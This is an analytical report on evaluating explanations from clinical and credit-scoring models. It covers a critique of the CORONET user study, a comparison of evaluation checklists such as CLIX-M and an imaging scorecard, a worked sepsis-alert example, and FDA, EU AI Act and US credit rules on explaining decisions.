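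Conflicts can still arise when a clinician remembers earlier charts. Suppose an albumin level of 32 pushed one patient's score strongly towards admission but hardly affected another's. When a third patient has the same level, the clinician has two precedents and no rule for choosing between them. The criterion was first introduced to address this problem, so the verdict is reasonable, even though each patient's chart is definite on its own.

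The scatter plot does not solve the problem, because it shows only the score and outcome of each patient in the training data. A clinician can see that a patient with a score of 0.8 died, but not what that patient's albumin was or how it affected the score.

Dependency plots would have helped more, because they show how a feature's contribution changes across its whole range. The developers had made these plots but did not show them to participants. Even these plots might not fully satisfy the criterion. If interactions between features made albumin's contribution differ among patients with the same albumin level, the plot would show a range of contributions for that level instead of a single value.

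The designers considered a related type of global graph, the partial dependence plot, but chose the bar chart because they found it more intuitive. They left out evidence of descriptive accuracy to avoid adding mental load, and the same reason presumably applies to ten more graphs. This is plausible for a busy ward, but the experiment did not test it, since no participants saw a version with the extra information. The developers could put such graphs on a separate page for clinicians who are learning to use the tool.

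### What the 23 participants thought

The participants included five consultants, seven senior trainees, three general practitioners, several nurses and a pharmacist. All worked with cancer patients who had COVID-19. In an online questionnaire, they read about ten invented patients and decided whether to admit or discharge each one. Every description included the patient's history, vital signs and blood results. Two experienced oncologists had agreed on the correct decisions beforehand.

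For the first five patients, participants saw only CORONET's score and recommendation. They then rated statements about the tool on a scale from 1 to 7. For the other five patients, they also saw the scatter plot and the bar chart, then rated the same statements again. The table shows how individual ratings changed. The 43% for reassurance and the 26% for better understanding are calculated from the other percentages in their rows.

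| Statement, shortened | Rated higher with explanations | Rated the same | Rated lower | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the information | 34% | 43% | 23% | 0.98 |
| CORONET helps me make safe decisions | 26% | 48% | 26% | 0.43 |
| I feel reassured when CORONET agrees with me | 22% | 43% | 35% | 0.75 |
| I understand when and why CORONET may be wrong | 26% | 57% | 17% | 0.28 |
| CORONET helps when I am less confident | 52% | 26% | 22% | 0.056 |

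The *p* value is the probability of a change at least this large if explanations made no difference. None of the changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. Explanations also made no significant difference to whether participants would use CORONET in their work, although 18 of the 23 found the bar chart easy to interpret and 15 found it convincing.

Wysocki and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that explanations did not improve most participants' ability to detect the model's errors. The ratings cannot show this, because they measure whether participants felt they understood the errors. A participant could accept or reject a wrong recommendation regardless of that feeling.

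The statement also combines two kinds of error. The first occurs because CORONET ignores complications of cancer treatment, which a clinician can learn. The second is harder to explain. When clinical experts examined the patients who had low scores and then needed oxygen or died, they found no obvious characteristic that could have warned them. It is unreasonable to expect a bar chart to make a clinician understand errors that the developers could not explain.

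People who felt they understood the errors better also tended to feel more reassured when the tool agreed with them. The correlation was 0.76, and it was the only one between changes in ratings that remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The two ratings may partly reflect a general liking for the tool. If the charts do make clinicians feel better informed and more reassured, checking whether their decisions improve becomes more important.

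### Two patients the tool would have sent home

The researchers designed two of the ten cases so that CORONET would wrongly recommend discharge. Daniel, one of the first five patients, had started chemotherapy for lymphoma three days earlier. His kidneys were failing and he had tumour lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells release their contents into the blood faster than the body can clear them. Christine, one of the second five, needed admission because she had recently had a course of chemotherapy. A clinician could find these reasons for admission in the case descriptions but not in the CORONET score.

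| Patient | What participants saw | Followed the wrong advice | Overrode it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Score and recommendation | 15 of 23 | 8 of 23 |
| Christine | Score, recommendation and explanation | 11 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

When CORONET's advice was correct, participants made the correct decision about 88% of the time. Wysocki and colleagues consider the ten cases similarly difficult and therefore attribute the poor results on Daniel and Christine to the tool's wrong advice. The advice is likely part of the reason, but these two cases also differed from the others in what a clinician had to notice. No participant judged these two cases without the tool, so the study does not show how many would have discharged Daniel or Christine anyway.

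Four more people rejected bad advice when it came with an explanation. But everyone saw Daniel without an explanation and Christine with one, so the difference could be due to the patients. Christine's need for admission may have been easier to recognise.

The order of the two sets could also explain this. Participants had already practised on five patients by the time they saw the explanations. Between the sets, they had also rated the statement that they understood when and why CORONET "may provide the wrong recommendation in some cases", which alone might have made them more suspicious of the advice about Christine.

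The numbers are also too small to rule out chance. Because the same 23 people judged both patients, the comparison depends on how many of them followed the advice for one patient and overrode it for the other. The published totals do not show this, but the strongest result consistent with them would be that four people overrode the advice only for Christine and nobody overrode it only for Daniel. If each of the four had been equally likely to override it for either patient, all four would override it for the same patient one time in eight (*p* = 0.125).

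CORONET's web page, *COVID-19 Risk in ONcology Evaluation Tool*, has a simpler way to prevent this kind of mistake. It displays a warning beside the result to "STOP AND CHECK" whether the patient has a cancer problem that requires admission. This warning addresses the reason for the wrong advice in both cases, which the bars cannot do. Wysocki and colleagues list only the coloured bar, scatter plot and bar chart as parts of the output, so participants may not have seen the warning.

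The web page also has a table of the five earlier patients most similar to the current one. The table shows whether they received chemotherapy, but chemotherapy is not one of the ten features the tool uses to calculate similarity. A clinician treating Christine might wrongly assume that these patients resembled her in this respect.

### Decision times and the two biases

Wysocki and colleagues also used decision times as evidence of automation bias (accepting a machine's advice too readily) and confirmation bias (favouring information that supports what one already believes). The table gives the median time per patient.

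| What participants saw | Decision agreed with CORONET | Decision went against CORONET |
|---|---|---|
| Score and recommendation | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score, recommendation and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

When people saw explanations, their decisions took more than twice as long if they went against the tool than if they agreed with it. The difference was statistically significant, and a randomly chosen opposing decision had about a 75% chance of being slower than a randomly chosen agreeing one. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations led people to think harder when they disagreed with the tool, which could reduce automation bias.

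But careful reading may have caused the disagreement. A participant who spent 84 seconds on Christine was more likely to notice the significance of her chemotherapy than one who spent 38. Christine probably also accounts for a large share of the slow decisions. If participants disagreed with correct advice about 12% of the time in the second set, they would have made about 11 such decisions, compared with 12 to override the advice about Christine. The 84-second figure may therefore reflect one complicated patient as much as explanations in general. The increase from 61 to 84 seconds, which is the relevant comparison for the claim, was also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17).

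The argument for confirmation bias is that explanations made participants faster when they agreed with the tool. Their time fell from 48 to 38 seconds, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.04), but they would probably have become faster with practice anyway. Wysocki and colleagues acknowledge that practice or loss of interest could explain why 13 of the 23 participants spent less time on the second set, and that the questionnaire could not distinguish these causes from over-reliance. Nine participants spent less than six minutes on all ten patients, an average of under 36 seconds per patient.

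The test also treated each decision as independent, although every participant made five decisions in each set. A few people who rushed through the second set could have produced much of the difference.

To detect confirmation bias, the researchers would also have needed to know what participants believed before seeing the advice, but they compared CORONET's recommendation only with the final decision. A clinician who had planned to admit Christine until the score misled her would count as agreeing with the tool, as would one who had intended to discharge Christine all along.

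Two other conclusions are stronger than the results behind them. Wysocki and colleagues claim "strong evidence" that explainable models help with ambiguous cases, but this rests on participants' own ratings and the *p* value of 0.056. They also say that explanations helped less experienced staff learn. Three participants who rated their knowledge as 2 out of 7 did find the tool more helpful with explanations, but nobody tested whether they had learned anything. The researchers caution that the small, varied group may not support statistically robust conclusions.

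A follow-up study could show half the participants Daniel with an explanation and Christine without one, and reverse this for the other half. It could ask for a decision before the advice appears, to show who changed their minds and in which direction. It should also include patients for whom CORONET wrongly recommends admission. Both errors in the experiment were wrong discharges, but in the group of 282 patients the tool recommended admission for most of those who had gone home.

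## Evaluation checklists for clinical explanations

Wysocki and colleagues assessed CORONET by argument, without a scale or fixed procedure, so another team could have judged the same screen differently. To make such assessments repeatable, several groups have listed the properties a clinical explanation should have and set out how to check them.

### Clarity, parsimony, completeness and soundness

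In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) reviewed five years of research on explainable AI. They argue that an explanation has to be interpretable, which requires clarity and parsimony, and faithful, which requires completeness and soundness.

- Clarity means that the explanation gives a single rationale, and that similar cases get similar rationales.
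- Parsimony means that the explanation is compact.
- Completeness means that it contains enough information to compute the output for a given input.
- Soundness means that it is true of the model.

Clarity is stricter than unambiguity in MUSE. An explanation that gives two nearly identical patients different reasons for the same score is not clear, even if each patient gets one definite reason. Completeness and parsimony together come close to simulatability. A full printout of a random forest is complete but too long to be parsimonious, and a list of the top three features is short but leaves out the rest of the model.

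Markus and colleagues then checked whether developers could measure each property without asking people. The table shows their findings for post hoc explanations of a single prediction.

| Type of explanation | Clarity | Parsimony | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local surrogate, such as LIME | No measure found | Measurable | Met by definition | Measurable |
| Feature contributions, such as SHAP | Measurable | Met if the features are understandable | No measure found | Measurable |
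| Examples, including counterfactuals | No measure found | Met if the example is understandable | No measure found | No measure found |

Some measures of clarity already existed, although their abstract gives it as an example of a property that still lacked them. For rule sets, they point to the counts of overlap and cover that Lakkaraju and colleagues had proposed. For feature contributions, a developer can take two nearly identical patients with nearly identical scores and check whether the feature contributions also match closely. Each test covers only half of the definition. The counts show whether a case has one rationale, and the comparison shows whether similar cases have similar rationales.

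Some of the other entries are too generous or too strict. A SHAP chart with 200 bars would count as parsimonious if a clinician understood each feature. Markus and colleagues found no measure of soundness for counterfactuals, but a developer can check whether a counterfactual is sound by running the model on the altered case.

Markus and colleagues address relevance in their guide to choosing a method, not in the four properties. The guide starts from the reason for wanting an explanation. For a hospital that wants to find errors in a model, they put fidelity first and prefer a readable model, or a surrogate if only a black box predicts well enough. For a clinician who has to justify a decision to a patient or colleague, they put interpretability first and suggest feature contributions or examples. The second recommendation is debatable, since a patient who receives a simple but false reason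 has not learned why the model gave its result. They acknowledge that post hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading.

### CLIX-M, item by item

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) turns a longer list of properties into a form that a project team can fill in. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Its 14 items draw on a qualitative study of ethical risks in clinical AI tools and on recent research. Clinicians assess items 2 to 4, and data scientists are responsible for items 5 to 14.

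| Item | What the team assesses or reports | Scale or method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | What the explanation is for, such as showing the main risk factors or finding bias | Written statement |
| 2. Domain relevance | Whether the explanation suits the clinical task | Very irrelevant, irrelevant, relevant, very relevant |
| 3. Coherence | Whether it agrees with clinical knowledge and reasoning | Very incoherent, incoherent, coherent, very coherent |
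| 4. Actionability | Whether it helps a clinician take safe and appropriate action | Not actionable, slightly actionable, actionable, highly actionable |
| 5. Correctness | How many explanations match a known right answer | Share of cases, or overlap with a marked region of an image |
| 6. Confidence | How certain the explanation itself is | Spread of feature rankings after resampling the data or retraining the model |
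| 7. Consistency | Whether different methods, settings or models give the same main features and directions | Feature agreement, sign agreement, rank correlation |
| 8. Robustness | How the team combined several explanation methods, if it did | Description |
| 9. Causal validity | Whether the explanation can identify causes | Discussion, with a comparison to known causes if the team uses a causal method |
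| 10. Narrative reasoning | How the explanation relates to the course of the patient's illness | Description |
| 11. Bias and fairness | What the explanation reveals about unequal treatment of groups | Global explanations combined with fairness measures |
| 12. Troubleshooting | How the main features differ between correct and incorrect predictions | Frequencies, averages and spread for each kind of result |
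| 13. Interpretation | What the findings mean in the light of earlier research | Discussion |
| 14. Limitations | What the explanation cannot support | Discussion |

The article's summary table and text describe the checklist inconsistently. Item 3 is "reasonableness" in the table but "coherence" in the text, and item 10 is listed under the model's attributes in one and the decision's attributes in the other.

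Only items 2 to 4 have rating scales. Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding the three ratings, because relevance, coherence and actionability are distinct concepts. A total would give only an overall impression of usability. They recommend asking several experts and treating the answers as ordered categories, since the step from "irrelevant" to "relevant" need not equal the step from "relevant" to "very relevant".

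The wording of the scales is another reason not to add their scores together. Relevance and coherence each have two negative categories, but actionability has only one, so the second-lowest answer is negative on the first two scales and weakly positive on the third. There is also no fixed pass mark, because the level a team should require depends on what the explanation is for.

Length of stay is an example of a feature that is relevant but not actionable. Patients who have been in hospital for a long time are more likely to deteriorate, but a clinician cannot change how long they have already been there. Brankovic and colleagues would keep such a feature in the model but show clinicians only features that are both highly relevant and actionable, with others as optional context. This keeps the screen short but makes the explanation less complete. If length of stay accounts for a third of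 a patient's score, the features shown by default will explain at most two thirds of it.

High ratings for actionability may also be easy to obtain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review of 51 studies, found that in 20 of 22 explicit assessments, clinicians considered explanations useful and possible to fit into their work. The measures included ratings of perceived usefulness, which do not show whether anyone acted differently.

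A more serious problem is that no item clearly requires a test of fidelity. The "correctness" item compares an explanation with the ground truth, not with the model. For images, one suggested measure is the hit rate, which records whether a heat map falls on a region known to matter. The checklist recommends the same measure for domain relevance. A heat map over a tumour would score well even if the network had relied on a text marker in the corner. Coherence has the same limitation, since it measures plausibility. Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) wanted explanations that fitted their own thinking, so a tool could satisfy them and score well on both correctness and coherence even if its explanations misdescribed the model.

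CLIX-M is provisional, and Brankovic and colleagues plan to refine it through a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts works towards a consensus over several rounds of questions. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (August 2026) still found no validated instrument that covered both technical fidelity and clinical relevance.

### Four tests for medical images

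In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) propose a two-part scorecard. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, but the article does not represent the agency's policy. In the descriptive part, a manufacturer states how the explanation method works, who will use it for what task, where it fails and how the manufacturer validated it. The other part reports results on four criteria in a fixed order: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness.

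To demonstrate the first three, Lago and colleagues used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. They trained a neural network to find lesions and explained its results with two kinds of heat map. Eigen CAM summarises the main patterns of activity inside the network, and Ablation CAM removes parts of the network to measure how much each contributes to the result.

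Consistency means that small changes in the input leave the explanation much the same. Lago and colleagues varied the X-ray dose and rotated the images, then compared the heat maps before and after. The maps changed noticeably even where the network's accuracy was stable, so a radiologist could see a different explanation just because a patient had moved.

For plausibility, the researchers compared the heat maps with the known positions of the lesions. One measure is intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

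$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap L|}{|H\cup L|}$$

Here *H* is the region the heat map highlights and *L* is the lesion. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the result is 50/150, or about 0.33. Ablation CAM's maps matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM's.

To test fidelity, developers can repeat Adebayo and colleagues' comparison with randomised networks. They can also check whether deleting the most important feature or region changes the output more than deleting a less important one. Masking the region that Ablation CAM rated highest made the network less accurate, whereas masking Eigen CAM's region largely did not. This result favours Ablation CAM, but perhaps partly because Ablation CAM chooses regions by a similar kind of removal. Lago and colleagues also acknowledge that accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to the network's reasoning.

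An explanation can be faithful to a model without being plausible. For example, a classifier might tell sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the image. A heat map highlighting that information would be implausible, because it misses the tumour, but it would describe the flawed classifier correctly.

This example conflicts with the order of the tests. An explanation must pass the plausibility test before developers test its fidelity, and must pass both before any clinician sees it. A developer who followed that order would discard the one heat map that exposed the fault. If an explanation is implausible, the developer should test its fidelity at once to find out whether the explanation or the model is wrong.

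Usefulness has two parts, clinical relevance and interpretability. Clinical relevance requires more than plausibility. If a tool rates breast density, its explanation should highlight the dense tissue, because that is what the radiologist has to assess. A heat map over a lump might look sensible, since radiologists search for lumps, but it would not help anyone rate the density. An explanation is interpretable if a clinician without AI expertise can understand it. Only studies with medical professionals can test usefulness, for example by comparing their accuracy or speed with and without the explanation. The demonstration did not include such a study.

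Like CLIX-M, the framework sets no pass marks. Manufacturers have to choose and justify thresholds for each task, so two products could both pass with very different levels of consistency.

### What healthcare studies measure

The systematic review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues shows that published research is far from covering these lists. They examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from real healthcare models, and recorded which properties each study measured, whatever the researchers called them.

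| Property | Studies | How researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation or the model | 33 | Only users' own reports in 17 |
| Trust | 30 or 31 (the review gives both) | Closed questions in 20 |
| Relevance to the task | 25 | Questionnaires in 14, qualitative findings in 11 |
| Users' performance | 23 | Users' answers compared with the correct ones |
| Cognitive load | 20 | A standard workload questionnaire in 5, the researchers' own in 9 |
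| Completeness | 3 | A formula, an interview and a closed question, in one study each |
| Reliance | 2 | A rating in one, users' comments in the other |
| Correctness with respect to the model | 1 | A formula |

The review distinguishes understanding an explanation from understanding the model's behaviour, using statements from the CORONET questionnaire as examples. The statement that the scatter plot is easy to interpret concerns the explanation, while the statement that the user understands when CORONET may be wrong concerns the model. Only two of the 82 studies used a questionnaire to test what users believed about how the model worked. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues find this surprising because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things.

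The review defines reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine, so the two studies it lists under reliance are not the only ones that examined whether people followed advice. It counts changes of mind after seeing a prediction or explanation under "explanation power", which 15 studies measured.

Twenty-five studies examined plausibility, or whether the explanation contained what users expected, but only one measured fidelity, or whether the explanation reflected how the model reached its output. This gap exists partly because the review included only studies with users, and developers can test fidelity without them. Even so, users in the other studies may have been rating explanations whose fidelity nobody had checked.

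Many studies were also small. Of the 41 that used only quantitative methods, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those listed this as a limitation. Most teams wrote their own questions, and almost none reused any from an earlier study. A rating of 4 out of 5 for "understanding" in one study therefore cannot be compared with a 4 in another. When few clinicians are available, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend thorough interviews instead of statistics.

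### How the frameworks match the four criteria

The table compares the frameworks with the four criteria and with fidelity, then lists what the frameworks add. Quotation marks show a framework's own name for a property.

| Property | Markus and colleagues | CLIX-M | Imaging framework | Systematic review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: "form of cognitive chunks", in 2 studies |
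| Relevance | Not scored, but guides the choice of method | Covered: "purpose", "domain relevance" and "actionability" | Covered: "clinical relevance", within "usefulness" | Covered: "relevance to the task" |
| Simulatability | Split between "completeness" and "parsimony" | Absent | Partly: "interpretability", within "usefulness" | Partly: "understanding model behaviour" |
| Unambiguity | Renamed "clarity" and extended to similar cases | Partly: agreement between methods, under "consistency" | Absent | Partly: "representativeness", in 3 studies |
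| Fidelity | Covered: "soundness" and "completeness" | No clear item | Covered | Covered: "correctness" and "completeness" |
| Plausibility | Absent | Added: "coherence", and in practice "correctness" | Added | Added: "information expectedness" |
| Consistency | Part of "clarity" | Added | Added | Part of "representativeness" |
| Uncertainty | Absent | Added: "confidence" in the explanation | Absent | Added: the model's certainty, in 4 studies |
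| Workload | Only as "parsimony" | Mentioned in notes, but not an item | Partly: time taken, within "usefulness" | Added: "cognitive load" |

Of the four criteria, relevance is the best preserved in these frameworks, probably because anyone designing a tool for clinicians has to ask what they will use it for. Modularity is almost absent. None of the first three frameworks would lead a team to ask whether a clinician can correctly read one SHAP bar without the others, although people are likely to read a bar chart one bar at a time.

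The frameworks also use "consistency" in different senses. In CLIX-M, it mainly means that other methods, settings or models would give the same explanation for the same patient. In the imaging framework, it means that the explanation stays stable when the image changes slightly. An explanation could be stable when a patient moves and still depend heavily on whether the developer chose SHAP or LIME.

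### CLIX-M applied to a sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital has a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a patient's score passes a threshold, the ward doctor sees an alert with three SHAP bars. The hospital, patient and all results below are invented.

Under item 1, the team writes that the bars should help a doctor decide within a few minutes whether to examine the patient and start treatment. Five clinicians rate each bar for items 2 to 4, and the table gives their middle answer. The last column shows the total, with answers scored from 1 to 4, although Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding them up.

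| Bar | Relevance | Coherence | Actionability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate raises the risk | Very relevant | Very coherent | Highly actionable | 12 |
| Eleven days in hospital raise the risk | Relevant | Coherent | Not actionable | 7 |
| Fast heart rate lowers the risk | Very relevant | Very incoherent | Slightly actionable | 7 |

The last two bars have the same total but require different responses. The days-in-hospital bar shows harmless context, which the team could move to a second screen. The heart-rate bar contradicts medical knowledge, since a fast heart rate is a common sign of sepsis, so the team has to find out why it appears.

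The data scientists complete the checklist from item 5 onward. For 40 past alerts, experts have identified the main sign of sepsis from the records, and the longest bar matches it in 28 of them, so correctness is 70%. For item 6, the data scientists draw 100 random samples of the patients and rank the features each time. Lactate comes first in 96 samples, but days in hospital ranges from second to ninth place, so its position on the chart means little. For item 7, they compare SHAP with LIME. The two methods share three of their top five features, a feature agreement of 0.6, and they give heart rate opposite signs.

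Item 8 does not apply, because the alert uses only one explanation method. Under item 9, the team states that the bars show associations and cannot be used to predict which treatment will work. For item 10, it examines how lactate changed in the hours before past alerts. For item 11, it compares false alarms and the main features across age groups and between men and women. Under item 12, the team finds that many false alarms concern patients whose lactate was high after a seizure. It records this under items 13 and 14 and adds a note to the screen.

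The team has completed the checklist but still does not know how the model uses heart rate. To find out, it could borrow a test from the imaging framework and rerun the model with a normal heart rate, leaving everything else unchanged. If the score rises, the fast heart rate does lower this patient's score, perhaps because patients with fast heart rates had received early treatment, as with asthma in the pneumonia data. If the score falls, the bar is a poor guide to how the model uses heart rate. The checklist does not test simulatability either, so the team would also have to ask doctors to predict whether the alert would sound for other patients.

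### How far raters agree

The ratings in the sepsis example would be of little use if another five clinicians gave different answers. Brankovic and colleagues recommend several raters but did not test how closely raters agree when using CLIX-M, so the evidence on agreement comes from other studies.

In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, doctors judged explanations from a tool that finds growths in the bowel. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.794, reported as fair. But Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.049, barely better than chance.

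Both figures can be right. Kappa, in its usual form, counts neighbouring answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" as a plain disagreement, whereas the intraclass correlation penalises large differences more than small ones. The study also reports the "average measure" of the correlation, which normally describes how reliable the average of the whole group is, not how reliable one doctor is. The two are related by

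$$r_k=\frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

where *r*₁ is the reliability of one rater and *r<sub>k</sub>* is that of the average of *k* raters. With ten raters, for example, a reliability of only 0.28 for each would give about 0.79 for their average. A panel's average rating may therefore be fairly dependable when a single clinician's is not.

Agreement is much higher when raters check facts. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, two evaluators checked explanations written by a language model, partly by comparing the order of risk factors in the text with the order in the SHAP results. Each found 99 of 100 explanations free of errors, and they agreed on all 100, for a kappa of 1.0.

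That perfect score depends on a single explanation. If each evaluator had judged a different explanation faulty, they would still have agreed on 98 of 100, but kappa would have fallen to about −0.01. Agreement was also easier on this task than on the clinical items in CLIX-M, because the SHAP ranking provides a right answer, while two experienced doctors can reasonably disagree about whether an explanation is "actionable" or "highly actionable".

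## Legal duties to explain decisions in medicine and credit

In medicine and credit, the law affects what developers have to explain, whereas checklists are voluntary. None of the rules below mentions modularity, simulatability or unambiguity, but a hospital or lender may still have to meet some of the four criteria to comply.

### Independent review of medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Since 2016, a federal statute has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, and the agency's current interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four conditions:

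- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Developers must meet the independent-review condition only to qualify for an exemption, so it is not a general duty to explain. A developer whose software fails the condition can still sell the software as a device under FDA oversight. Software that analyses images, such as mammograms, is a device however well it explains its output. The guidance is not binding, so developers may satisfy the condition in ways other than those the agency recommends.

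To support independent review, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. This applies to all software, however complex and whether or not it is proprietary. Developers should also put the information most relevant to the decision first, to avoid overloading the user.

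In one of the agency's examples, software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease by applying practice guidelines. It identifies the guidelines and shows how the patient's details match their criteria, so a doctor can read the guidelines and reach her own conclusion. She could probably simulate the tool too, since it only applies criteria that she can apply herself.

Another example fails. An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites uses the radiologist's report and the medical record to suggest what to do after a patient's annual mammogram. The doctor does not learn exactly which information the algorithm considers, which key variables influenced the recommendation, or whether the developers kept their training and validation data separate.

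A SHAP chart might supply those key variables, and the guidance would not require the doctor to predict the tool's recommendation for the next patient. The condition is therefore weaker than simulatability and closer to relevance, since the developer has to name a user and a decision and provide what that user needs to make that decision.

"Basis" also covers the evidence for the recommendation, which the four criteria leave out. The FDA describes a tool that ranks depression treatments using published studies. The tool discloses its inputs but fails because it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. A doctor could use that information to judge whether the recommendation is right, whereas simulating the tool would only let her predict what it would recommend.

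The FDA pays less attention to fidelity. It wants developers to describe the studies that validated the recommendations, but it does not ask them to test whether the variables on the screen are the ones the algorithm used. It says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing, so a tool could qualify without anyone checking that doctors can spot its mistakes.

Software that supports urgent decisions cannot qualify for the exemption. The agency thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and that people over-rely on automated advice more when they have to act quickly. Its examples of devices include sepsis alarms, so the invented sepsis alert in the previous section would be a device even if all three of its bars were excellent. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk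 of cardiovascular events from a few standard measurements, but it would still oversee the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

CORONET would be a borderline case if its developers sought the exemption. Its bar chart shows the key variables, and its scatter plot resembles an accepted example in which software for chronic lung disease compares a patient with similar people in a database. But deciding whether to admit a cancer patient with COVID-19 may be urgent, and the FDA might treat "admit" as a directive rather than a recommendation.

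### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate provisions for the organisation that uses a high-risk system and for the people affected by its decisions. Under Article 13, the developer must make the system transparent enough for the user, such as a bank or hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks.

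Article 86 gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

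Both articles require a form of relevance, but for different readers. A bank may need to know for which borrowers the model performs badly, while a refused borrower needs to know what counted against her. Neither article requires simulatability, because someone can interpret one output without being able to predict the next. The phrase "main elements" does not require a single reason either.

Explaining the system's role in the decision adds useful information that a SHAP chart doesn't contain. A borrower might learn that the loan officer follows the model in nearly every case, or that the model only flagged a missing document and the officer refused the loan for another reason.

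Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, notes that AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists them, along with systems for emergency patient triage, and the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only systems in that annex. Many medical tools are instead high-risk because they are regulated medical devices. A hospital is entitled to information about such a tool under Article 13, but its patients cannot use Article 86 to demand an explanation.

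Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission originally proposed making the start date depend on when technical standards were available.

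The amendment postponed Article 13, but the date for Article 86 is less clear. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide from another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and warns against assuming a blanket extension. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so one could argue that it already applies. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that makes credit scoring high-risk is in the postponed Section 1 of Chapter III. A borrower refused a loan before December 2027 therefore cannot be sure she has a right to an explanation under the Act.

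### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American credit applicants have had a more definite right for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal.

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty. In its press release, it called for specific and accurate explanations (CFPB, 2022). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the regulator would not accept a generic statement that the applicant had failed to meet the lender's own standards. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) points out that using a model may itself break the law if the model is so complex that the lender cannot say why it refused someone.

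The CFPB's later *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) states that lenders using AI cannot rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulator's sample forms if those reasons do not accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

The CFPB has since withdrawn its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), along with 66 other guidance documents, with effect from 12 May 2025. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB reasoned that guidance going beyond the statutes was unlawful, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only if this was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance. Lenders still have the duty to explain their decisions, which comes from the Act and Regulation B, but the guidance stating that a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to do so is no longer in effect.

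The word "accurate" requires fidelity, and "specific" excludes reasons too vague to be relevant. Listing the reasons separately also implies some modularity, because it presents each one as though it made sense alone. This works well when one fact settles the matter, but in many refusals no single fact does. As an example of a decisive fact, *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who applies for a large loan with no credit history, which outweighs all the evidence in their favour.

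### A refusal notice from ranked contributions

In an invented example, a lender uses a model to score applicants based on whether they have a short credit history (under three years), high card use (over 70% of the credit limit) and many recent applications for credit. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 610.

| Short history | High card use | Many recent applications | Score | Decision |
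|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 700 | Approved |
| No | No | Yes | 670 | Approved |
| Yes | No | No | 660 | Approved |
| Yes | No | Yes | 630 | Approved |
| No | Yes | No | 680 | Approved |
| No | Yes | Yes | 650 | Approved |
| Yes | Yes | No | 580 | Refused |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 550 | Refused |

Anna has all three characteristics, so she scores 550. Compared with an applicant who has none of them, SHAP attributes 70 of the 150 lost points to her short history, 50 to her card use and 30 to her recent applications. The lender turns this ranking into a notice:

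1. Length of credit history
2. Proportion of available credit in use
3. Number of recent credit applications

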